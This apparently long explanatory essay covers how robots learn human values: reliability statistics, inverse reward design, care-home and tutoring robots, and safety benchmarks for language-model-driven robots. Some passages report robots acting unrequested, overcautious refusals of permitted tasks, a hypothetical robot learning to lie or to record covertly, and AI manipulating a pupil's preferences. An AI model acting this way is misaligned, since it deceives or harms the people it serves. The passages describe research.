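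Suppose the arm makes n trips without a spill. If it spills with probability p on each trip, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for use with more than 30 patients. With fewer trials, the exact formula is better.

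| Trips without a spill | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Eight perfect deliveries make a convincing video, but they are compatible with an arm that spills nearly one cup in three.

For continuous operation, the chance of T hours without failure is e^(−λT), where λ is the failure rate per hour. Showing that the rate is below one failure per billion hours requires λT to reach 3, which takes three billion failure-free hours. Working day and night, one robot would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand robots would need about 342 years.

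Targets of this order are normal for life-critical systems such as aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing ten copies until the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average. Fixing faults during testing doesn't make the method practical. For one program, they estimated that 23 faults would have to be removed and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

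Cars are an easier case because fatal crashes are more frequent than that, and fleets are large. Kalra and Paddock still concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone couldn't show that autonomous vehicles cause few enough deaths and injuries. Showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, as Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports. But the calculation assumes that the same software drives every mile, and a company that updates its software along the way is testing several versions.

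More frequent harms are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, the robotaxis would have roughly 64 crashes and human drivers about 200.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Three hundred trips across Ana's desk without an error are little evidence of how the robot will do at Ben's desk, and no evidence of what it will do when someone leaves a child's drawing where the laptop used to be.

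### Where the demonstrations are silent

A learned reward still gives a number for situations that no demonstration covered, and *GIFT* warns that this number may be arbitrary or misleading. Just detecting that the number is arbitrary would help the robot.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to work this out. In its example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she had not considered. If it takes her reward literally, it drives straight through, because the reward has no penalty for lava.

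Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. The model assumes that she was more likely to write a reward if it produced good behaviour on her test maps:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour on the test maps)

Here β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Since her maps contained no lava, every lava weight would have produced the same behaviour on them, so the robot can't tell which one she would have wanted.

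Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1 and the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −20, 0 and +20. The short route takes six steps, one of them on lava, and the long route takes ten.

| Lava weight | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +20 | +14 | −10 |
| Average score | −6 | −10 |
| Worst score | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average still crosses the lava, because the two extremes cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the plan with the best worst case, so it takes the longer route around the lava.

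In simulation, this reduced the share of runs that hit lava, even when the robot had no lava feature and only 50 numbers describing the appearance of each square. It worked less well when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had the harder task of finding weights on the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and estimating how uncertain those weights were. A robot that took the reward literally also did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to label some lava as the target. An arm that relies on its labels could make the same mistake on a desk. If its camera software can label objects only as "laptop" or "paper", it may label a tablet as paper, and the arm may carry the cup straight over it.

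*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies the idea to robots that learn by watching. The less often demonstrators crossed a type of terrain, the less certain the robot is about what weight to give it, and the robot avoids terrain it is very uncertain about. This is a sensible default, although people may have avoided the terrain only because it wasn't on their way.

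### Fixed limits and handing over

Engineers can also set limits on the learned policy that learning can't change. They might cap the arm's speed and force near people, or have a separate program check every planned movement and replace dangerous ones with a safe fallback. These limits don't depend on what the robot has learned about people's values, so they can still work when the learned reward is wrong. But they have to be simple enough to verify, and simple rules are often crude, like the earlier fifty-centimetre rule that made it impossible to hand over the cup.

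Even a rule as basic as "don't move unless asked" is hard to add after training. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six simulated robot policies an empty instruction, and all six started moving in every trial. In 30.5% to 94.0% of trials, five of them completed a task nobody had requested. Their training data contained no examples of holding still on request, and some datasets leave out moments when the robot is still.

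The researchers tried three remedies:

- Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six.
- An external gate compared the actions planned for the instruction with those planned for an empty one, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked for five of the six on inputs that contained no task. An impossible request can still change the planned actions, though, and then the gate has no reason to close.
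- Further training on examples of holding still prevented unrequested tasks when the input contained no task. But it kept the arm reliably in place in only one of three training runs, and it didn't stop the robot from starting on impossible requests.

A safe fallback can be just as hard to find. Cutting the power stops a fixed industrial arm, but it makes a humanoid robot collapse, possibly onto someone. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes PRISM, a monitor that the institute's researchers developed with Siemens and announced in September 2026. The robot's fallback is to stand with its arms at its sides, but this can be risky on a slippery floor, in a crowd or when the robot is holding something. The researchers used simulation to find the conditions in which the robot can stop safely, and PRISM alerts a human operator when the robot may be outside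 those conditions.

The operator needs enough time and information to help. If a robot arm hands over control when a cup is already tipping, the operator takes the blame for a spill they had no time to prevent. The robot should ask for help while it can still wait safely, and show what it is unsure about.

Too much caution also makes a robot miss good outcomes. In the lava example, the unfamiliar square might have been worth +20, but a robot that always plans for the worst would still avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and suggest that it ask the designer instead.

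Asking too often also wears people out. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 has a real problem, and the arm's detector catches 99% of these but also flags 5% of harmless deliveries. In 1,000 deliveries, Ana, Ben and Cleo would get about 51 alarms, only one of them real. They would probably start approving the flagged deliveries without looking. A less sensitive detector would interrupt them less but miss more problems, so the engineers have to decide how many needless alarms to accept for each scald prevented. They should also report how many cups the arm delivered, because an arm that never moves would pass any test that counts only spills.

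## Household and care robots

Most robots in homes today vacuum floors or mow lawns, and they need to learn few values beyond not hurting pets. A few companies now sell or promise robots that could also fetch things, tidy up and help someone wash. People still control these robots remotely for much of their work.

### What is in homes in late 2026

Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024 and should ship around 82,000 in 2026, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 last year but only the low thousands were doing useful work. Most of the rest were for entertainment.

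The best-known humanoid on sale for homes is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, and an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (October 2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, has admitted that remote operators will do most of the work at first. Owners schedule the sessions and list the chores, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, and NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy. 1X describes remote operation as a short-term plan for making the robot autonomous.

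These sessions are also demonstrations, but the operator doesn't live in the house. If the operator folds the towels in thirds, the recording shows their guess about how the owner wants them folded.

Other companies are further behind in homes. Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid until late 2027 because of problems with its hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Google DeepMind's newest robot model can make a humanoid walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). But the company tells users of an earlier model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare.

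Companies' videos can give a more optimistic impression. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of them in October. Three, all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting by itself, and five came with no information either way.

A robot also has to be much more reliable to do care work than to appear in a video. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, makes 100 mistakes a day.

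### A very hot bath

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident tells a robot, "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." Suppose the resident is Edith, who is 84 and wants the water very hot.

Suppose a care robot has watched carers run 300 baths, with a thermometer in the tub. Every bath was between 37 and 40 degrees Celsius, and all twenty baths for one resident, Edith, were 38. The robot could learn from the carers to run the cold tap first, stir the water, test it with an elbow, warm a towel, shut the door and never leave a resident alone in the tub.

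The robot couldn't learn from the recordings why no bath goes above 40 degrees. The carers may be afraid of scalding someone, or a valve on the tap may limit the temperature. Residents may like cooler water, or the carers may use one temperature for everybody to save time. The robot could learn almost nothing about Edith's taste from her baths, since a carer chose the temperature each time. And because nobody ran a bath at 45 degrees, the recordings contain no evidence of how a bath that hot would affect her.

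Copying carers also causes problems. When a resident asks for a hotter bath, a busy carer may run it at the usual temperature and say it's hotter, and a robot trained on that would learn to lie. When a resident undresses, a considerate carer looks away. A robot could learn to turn its head too but keep recording with its cameras, which would not protect the resident's dignity.

So the robot has to ask, and the obvious question is the wrong one. Suppose a 42-degree bath is worth 4 to Edith compared with her usual one, unless she has lost some of the feeling in her skin. In that case she might not notice that she was being burned, and the bath is worth −40. If the robot puts the chance of this at one in ten, the hotter bath is worth

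0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 40 = −0.4

on average, so the robot would run the usual bath. Asking Edith "Are you sure?" doesn't help, because she would say yes in either case. Letting her test the water with her hand has the same weakness. But if a nurse knows whether Edith can feel heat properly, asking the nurse raises the average to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

The robot should therefore ask the nurse, "Can Edith feel when water is too hot for her?" It should ask before bath day, out of other residents' hearing and preferably with Edith taking part, since this is her medical information. It can then tell Edith that it will make the bath warmer than usual and ask her to say when it's right. She would trust the robot less if it timed these conversations badly. In an experiment reported in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked with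 a humanoid robot and trusted it less when it interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions.

The nurse's answer doesn't settle who decides how hot the bath should be. If Edith can feel heat and understands the risk, she may reasonably want a hotter bath than her carers would choose, as she could have had in her own house. The recordings show what this home has been doing, which may be more cautious than it is entitled to be. Edith, the nurse and the home have to agree on a maximum, say 42 degrees. Engineers should then build it in as a fixed limit that no amount of comfort can outweigh, leaving Edith to choose any temperature below it.

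If she wants a hotter bath than the limit allows, the robot should tell her so and ask why she wants the heat. A warmer room or a longer soak might help stiff hips just as much, but neither would satisfy someone who has taken scorching baths for sixty years and likes them.

Before relying on the robot, the staff should ask it for a cool bath. If it runs the water at 38°C again, it has learned the routine but hasn't learned to listen to Edith. They should also give it a faulty thermometer and see whether a separate valve still stops the water. A camera can't measure how hot the water is, but it can help with the water level. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model finds key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring a cup of coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is close enough for turning off a tap.

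### Common sense from text, with rules on top

None of the 300 recordings shows a scald, but language models train on text that describes many. Using a language model that can also interpret images is the main current alternative to learning by watching. The model receives the camera picture and the request, plans the steps, and passes each one to software that moves the robot. Developers can put a set of written rules, which they call a *constitution*, before the request.

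*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents robot constitutions and a test for them. The test, ASIMOV, consists of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The team started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. They used a model to describe a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator to draw it. They then used the first model to generate instructions with good, neutral and bad consequences, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Other questions came from US hospital records of injuries and from ethical dilemmas, including some from science fiction.

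The team assembled constitutions from the generated rules and used a language model to amend them. The model invents a case where a rule gives a bad result, then rewrites the rule to cover it. For instance, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could rule out life-saving surgery. The amended law lets the robot minimise harm instead.

The scores below are the percentages of answers that matched people's judgements. For the adversarial test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution.

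| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| A two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The team's headline figure of 84.3% depends heavily on the adversarial test. In normal use, the best rules improved the score by only about five points. Some of that gain may come from the question's wording, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. The constitution with the best average is about 300,000 characters long, so hardly anyone in a care home would read it.

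Rules can also cause mistakes in a kitchen. In a live demonstration, one constitution led the model to object to cutting a banana, which it classed as fragile, and an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Some generated rules suit Edith's bath, such as "I should communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions." But a robot that followed this rule literally would ask her permission for each tap.

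### Recognising danger and avoiding it

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models on a new version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. The top models scored 74% at judging how an action would change the danger. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text. The researchers also told models about a robot's physical limits and asked them to point to objects it could handle safely. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers violated those limits.

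Newer models have improved on this. Google's April 2026 model beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on written injury scenarios and 10% on video, according to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. In July, Google added ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada says it tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Of these abilities, asking for help matters most for the bath.

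A model that can describe a danger may still steer a robot into it. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested six recent models controlling robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones, though not every model did both. Without added safeguards, the share of runs that caused or nearly caused harm ranged from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77% for Grok 4.7 on the real arm. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Two failures would be especially worrying in a care home. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of someone who had just mentioned a pear allergy, and Gemini 4 Argon put several pills in a cup for someone who could take only one, though both models rarely forgot such information.

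The researchers then gave each model a written safety policy and had a second, faster model check the task, each action, and steps such as opening the gripper. Harm fell for every model they tested this way, to between 0% and 38%. They didn't test the policy and the checks separately, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the policy alone. Four models had no harmful runs on the real arm, but each had only 13 runs, so the 95% upper bound on each model's failure rate is 21%.

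Each of those four safely completed 11 of the 13 real tasks. The two they never completed were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. The researchers compared two of these models with their behaviour in simulation, where they rarely declined such tasks. The researchers therefore think the presence of a real person made the models overcautious. Other safeguards could have the same effect on a care robot. Google's ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it when the area is clear. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for humanoids, counts any movement within half a metre of a person as a violation. The same rule stopped the coffee arm from handing over a cup, and it would stop a care robot from passing Edith a towel.

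Common sense learned from text can also include people's prejudices. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on robot tasks, including home assistance. Some models labelled mute people untrustworthy, and some accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids. Those models are now old, but the test is still worth running. A care home could repeat a request for a bath, changing only the resident's ethnicity or disability, and see whether the robot offered a different temperature.

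Written knowledge makes up for much of what observation misses about danger. A robot can avoid scalding someone without ever having seen a scald, and a model can suggest features that an engineer forgot. Written knowledge helps much less with what is particular to Edith. General text doesn't include how hot she likes her bath or whether she can feel her feet, and a rule about consent doesn't determine whose consent counts when she and her daughter disagree. A care robot needs text to learn about hazards, but it has to learn the rest by watching and asking. How well that works over months is unknown, because *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that no benchmark yet measures how well real robots fulfil real users' intentions across repeated sessions.

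### Other people and regretted habits

The residents of a home want different things, and the robot has to work out who wants what. If the lounge window is open every morning, one person may love fresh air while five others put up with the cold. One resident's deep, hot bath may use up the water that a neighbour wanted at nine. The home can settle the conflict over hot water with an agreed rota, but to interpret the open window, the robot has to know who opened it and who wanted it closed but was too polite to close it.

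Guests are even harder to learn from, because a visitor who finishes a plate of liver may be eating it out of politeness. If a three-year-old throws a cup on the floor every day, a robot using the noisily rational model would wrongly conclude that the cup belongs there. Children also give orders, and a robot that obeys everyone equally might hand a child the pills from a grandmother's bedside. The robot has to know who is speaking and what that person is allowed to ask for.

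People also have habits they wish they didn't have. Suppose a resident asks for whisky at ten every night and regrets it every morning. A robot that observes him only in the evenings will become more and more certain that he wants it, and may start bringing it before he asks. If the robot also hears his regrets in the morning, it has conflicting evidence about what he wants, and more observation won't show which to follow.

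Frank could decide this himself in advance. He might tell the robot never to offer whisky and, if he asks for it, to remind him of what he said and wait ten minutes. If he still wants it, the robot brings it. But if the robot hid the bottle, it would be overruling him based on its own theory about which of his wishes reflects what he really wants.

### Being watched

To learn Edith's wishes, the robot has to watch her, even at times when she would most like privacy. Ynetnews' *NEO* quotes Børnich as saying, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product." 1X lets owners choose when operators may take control and keep a remotely controlled NEO out of rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms. It also offers to blur people. Børnich admits that a security breach is always possible.

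Some people won't accept a robot that learns from data in their homes. When TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about one, 340 of the 870 who answered called it awful and a breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy with the idea (*Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*). Followers chose whether to answer, so the poll is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Kyle Vogt, who is building a home robot at another company, expects convenience to win people over. In The Robot Report, he points to Airbnb and Uber, which also raised privacy concerns.

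The protections also make learning harder. If owners make their bathrooms off limits, 1X will collect plenty of footage of laundry but none of baths, so its robots will learn less about the situations where dignity and safety matter most. Blurring Edith's face hides any wince from the operator, and a wince may be the earliest sign that the water is too hot. The footage will also come mostly from people who don't mind cameras, whose other preferences may be unusual too.

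Keeping the data in the building would help with some of this. Google has a model that runs on the robot itself and can adapt to a new two-armed body with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. A similar approach might let a robot learn Edith's routine without sending video to anyone, though Google developed the method for new bodies, not new people. The robot could also keep only what it needs, such as the water temperature and whether she asked for more heat, and delete the pictures.

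In a care home, one resident's consent to being recorded isn't enough, because the robot's camera also records carers, visitors and other residents, some of whom have dementia and can't give informed consent. Carers who know the robot is recording may also follow the rules more strictly and chat less, though some residents like them for chatting and bending the rules.

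## Teaching robots

A carer who runs a bath for someone has done the job once that person is comfortable in it, but a maths teacher who gives a pupil the answer may make her comfortable without teaching her anything. A robot that learns from good teachers would have to learn when to help, when to wait and when to let a pupil get something wrong. Recordings of lessons contain plenty of examples of all three, but they rarely include the teacher's reasons.

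### The reason behind a question

In one online lesson, a tutor asked a primary-school pupil for the value of 6 × 9 + 2, and the pupil said 99. A good reply might be "What is 6 times 9?" The tutor could be making the problem smaller, hinting at the order of operations, or checking whether the pupil knows the nine times table, and the recorded question would be the same in each case. If the pupil says 54, a tutor who was hinting can let the pupil finish alone, while a tutor who was checking has ruled out one explanation for the mistake and still has to find the right one.

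Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, tried to recover these reasons by interviewing four experienced maths teachers. They identified three decisions behind a reply: what kind of error the pupil made, which strategy to use, and what the strategy is for. Experts then labelled 700 real conversations with these decisions. Raters gave the experts' own replies a preference score of 1.26. Replies by the language model GPT-4 scored 0.54 when written from the conversation alone, 0.95 with the expert's decisions added, and 0.32 with random decisions added.

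Interviews have limits, though. Gombolay's *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* cites research showing that experts may not think in rules they can put into words, and that how people say they do a task differs from how they do it.

Software may sometimes explain experts' decisions better than the experts do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model novice and expert teachers' replies to the same pupil mistakes and had it write a guide to how the experts decide. Novices who trained with this guide scored closer to the experts than novices who trained with a guide based on interviews with the expert teachers. But the scores measured whether a reply was useful, caring and human-sounding, and the guide mainly captured how experts communicate, so the study doesn't show whether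 the guide contained the experts' real reasons. It also doesn't show whether the guide helps pupils learn, because no pupil received the new replies.

### A robot that learned from one tutor

The closest test with a physical robot was published in 2019. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, describes a small humanoid robot that helped children aged eight to ten with a game about food webs. Each child moved ten animals around a touchscreen and had to feed them to keep them alive. The robot could congratulate or encourage the child, repeat the rules, point something out, or move an animal towards its food as a hint. It had 655 possible actions, counting every combination of animals and objects, and 210 numbers described the situation.

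The tutor was a psychology PhD student who didn't know the hypotheses or how the software learned. She sat out of the child's view with a tablet and at first chose all of the robot's actions herself. The robot soon began to suggest actions, which it carried out after a short delay unless she cancelled them. When she chose an action, she could also mark which features of the game had mattered. The robot stored the action with those features and later looked for the most similar stored situation. It therefore had part of the reason for each action, which most recordings leave out. But it copied her choices without inferring what she wanted for the children.

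The researchers compared three groups of 25 children. One group had a robot that only gave instructions, one had the supervised robot, and one had a robot that acted alone using what it had learned from the 25 supervised sessions. Each child played four rounds and took a knowledge test before, halfway through and after.

The robot learned the tutor's timing. For each kind of action, it waited about as long after the child had last fed an animal whether or not the tutor was supervising. It didn't learn how often to act, and it gave different numbers of congratulations, encouragements, hints and rule reminders than the tutor did. Children with an active robot, supervised or not, discovered more correct feeding links than those with the passive one. Senft (2018) reports in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* that the game measures improved by 10 to 30%.

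The tests showed no such benefit. On average, children learned 12% of what they didn't already know with the passive robot, 11% with the supervised one and 14% with the autonomous one, and the differences weren't meaningful. If the tutor's help didn't raise test scores, there was no reason to expect a perfect copy of it to do so. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the learned behaviour with random or hand-designed behaviour, so any talkative robot might have done as well in the game.

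A log of one minute with the 23rd child shows how often the tutor chose to hold back. Of the robot's eight suggestions, she approved two, replaced two with a hint of her own, and answered four with "wait". One "wait" came after the child had tried several times to feed an apple to a dragonfly and the robot had suggested encouragement. She may have wanted the child to work out the mistake, or thought encouragement would prolong it. The tablet at least recorded that she had decided to wait, which a video of the lesson wouldn't have shown.

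She also rejected some good suggestions, but the software counted every rejected suggestion as a mistake, scored −1. In the third session she wrote in her diary, "I'm dismissing robot's suggestion more than I actually want to", and by the thirteenth she had noticed that she was automatically skipping good ones. The robot suggested things too often for her to consider them all, so she probably rejected some only because she was busy. She reported that the work got easier, but she accepted about as many suggestions at the end as at the beginning.

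### Software tutors since then

The most direct successors are tutoring programs without a robot body. In May and June 2025, the LearnLM team at Google and Eedi tested a similar arrangement with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). LearnLM, a language model fine-tuned for teaching, drafted chat messages to pupils who had made a maths mistake. Seventeen qualified teachers approved, edited or rewrote every draft.

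| Help after a mistake | Same question right on second try | First question on next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with at most two characters changed. Their other edits most often changed the pace (44.3%), usually because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience, while 19.5% changed the tone. The model had learned to ask good questions, but the tutors still had to decide when it should stop. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic is also uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.4 to +12.4, and was achieved by the model and the tutor together.

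AI tutors can now match human tutors without supervision, at least for exam preparation. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that in an experiment with 2,383 people studying for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, AI tutoring produced learning gains equivalent to expert human tutoring. One of the AI tutors did so at less than a nine-hundredth of the cost.

Copying teachers' conversations doesn't reliably produce such results. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) cite work in which training on tutoring dialogues made a language model less factual and worse at reasoning. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutors they reviewed, ten measured whether people learned anything, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

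### Next month's score

That gap matters because a tutor's most important results come late. Suppose Maya, an eleven-year-old, works through ten kinds of fraction problem with a robot, and a month later takes a test on the same ten kinds without help.

| What the robot does when Maya is stuck | Right today | Right next month |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a hint at once | 9 | 3 |
| Waits two minutes, then gives a hint | 7 | 6 |
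| Never gives a hint | 4 | 4 |

A robot that counts only today's correct answers gives hints at once. If it counts today's answers and test answers equally, waiting scores 13 and hinting at once scores 12. But learning systems usually discount later rewards, and at a discount factor of 0.99 per exchange, with 500 exchanges before the test, each correct test answer counts for only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The robot then goes back to instant hints unless someone weights each test answer about a hundred times as heavily as one of today's. Rewarding smiles would be even worse, because the robot could get them by giving easy problems and praise.

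The figures are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults solved fraction problems for about ten minutes, some with an AI assistant that could supply the answers. When the assistant disappeared without warning, those who had used it solved 57% of the remaining problems, while those who had worked alone solved 73%. In a larger repeat, the figures were 71% and 77%. People who said they had mostly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose whether to ask for answers or hints, so other differences between these two groups may explain part of the gap.

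*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial at TU Munich with a similar result. Programming students with AI help scored higher on an exercise but learned no more than students without it, even when the AI was a tutor designed to guide them rather than solve the problem.

Pupils can improve on a measure of learning without learning more. Khan Academy, an educational non-profit, checks whether pupils get the next problem right without help from its AI tutor, Khanmigo. This is better than counting answers they got with help, but the next problem comes in the same session. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter rule with more than 6,000 American pupils, some of whom had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The rule raised the share who managed this on the first exercise by 28.7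 percentage points, but by itself it produced no clear gain on a test a week later. Adding an AI tutor to the rule raised scores on the practised material by about three points, but this gain was only marginally significant.

A robot could wait for the late result, but one classroom wouldn't give it enough data. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same AI tutor, but for half of them an algorithm also chose the difficulty of each problem. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Researchers need about 700 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size with a simple comparison, so a robot with a class of 30 would have to teach for decades to reach that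 number.

Chung and colleagues' algorithm estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling from their attempts at problems and their chats with the tutor. It planned problems to raise the student's estimated mastery without waiting for the exam, which later tested whether the plan had worked. This is probably the most practical approach for a robot too, provided that somebody keeps testing the pupils afterwards. Otherwise, the robot could become very good at raising an estimate that no longer closely matches what pupils know.

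### Changing what a pupil wants

Good teachers deliberately get pupils to enjoy things they used to hate, and even a perfect measure of learning would miss this. Most methods for learning values assume that a person's reward function stays the same while the robot studies it, but a teacher can succeed by changing a pupil's reward function.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the person's wishes, beliefs and moods, θ, change along with the state of the world:

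T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This gives the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the machine's action a. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same lesson can be good under one θ and bad under another, and someone has to decide which θ to evaluate it by.

Suppose Maya likes getting answers and rates each week of that at +5. She rates a week of hard puzzles at −10. After four weeks of puzzles she would come to enjoy them, and would then rate a week of puzzles at +8 and a week of answers at −5. The robot can spend a 30-week school year on one or the other. Here is what it would do under six of the eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare:

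| Who judges the year | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maya as she is now | Gives answers | Holds her to wishes she might outgrow |
| Maya week by week | Sets puzzles | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Maya at the end of the year | Sets puzzles | Approves of any change she ends up liking |
| Maya as she would have become without the robot | Gives answers, if she would never have come to like puzzles | Can't help her develop further |
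| A standard somebody else has chosen | Whatever that standard favours | Somebody needs the authority to choose it |
| Every possible Maya, each compared with having no robot | Nothing | Rules out most teaching |

When the weekly scores are added up, the better choice depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Over 30 weeks, puzzles score 4 × (−10) + 26 × 8 = 168 and answers score 150. Over a ten-week term, puzzles score 8 and answers 50. The change in Maya puts puzzles ahead only after 24 weeks. Carroll and colleagues show that planning further ahead gives a machine more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so. They also show that planning over a short period can hide the damage, as when a website's clickbait gets attention today and loses trust later. A robot that plans only a short way ahead can miss the harm from instant hints in the same way.

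Adults often thank a teacher they resented at the time, but Maya's later approval is an unreliable standard because the robot could influence it. Suppose the robot could also praise her for easy quizzes until she loved them and rated each week at +10. She would be sincerely grateful, even though the year had been wasted. Judged from the end of the year, the quizzes would score 300 and the puzzles only 240.

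A robot that acts on a child's present wishes could also serve her badly. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes. The same could happen to a child who wants to be a concert pianist.

The last standard in the table protects every version of Maya, but no mixture of answers and puzzles satisfies both the Maya who hates puzzles and the Maya who loves them, so the robot does nothing. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight standards either permit influence people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. They note that in education, influence may be the whole purpose. The most workable option for a school is therefore a standard chosen by other people. Schools already operate this way, but the people choosing the standard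 disagree.

### Pupils, parents and schools

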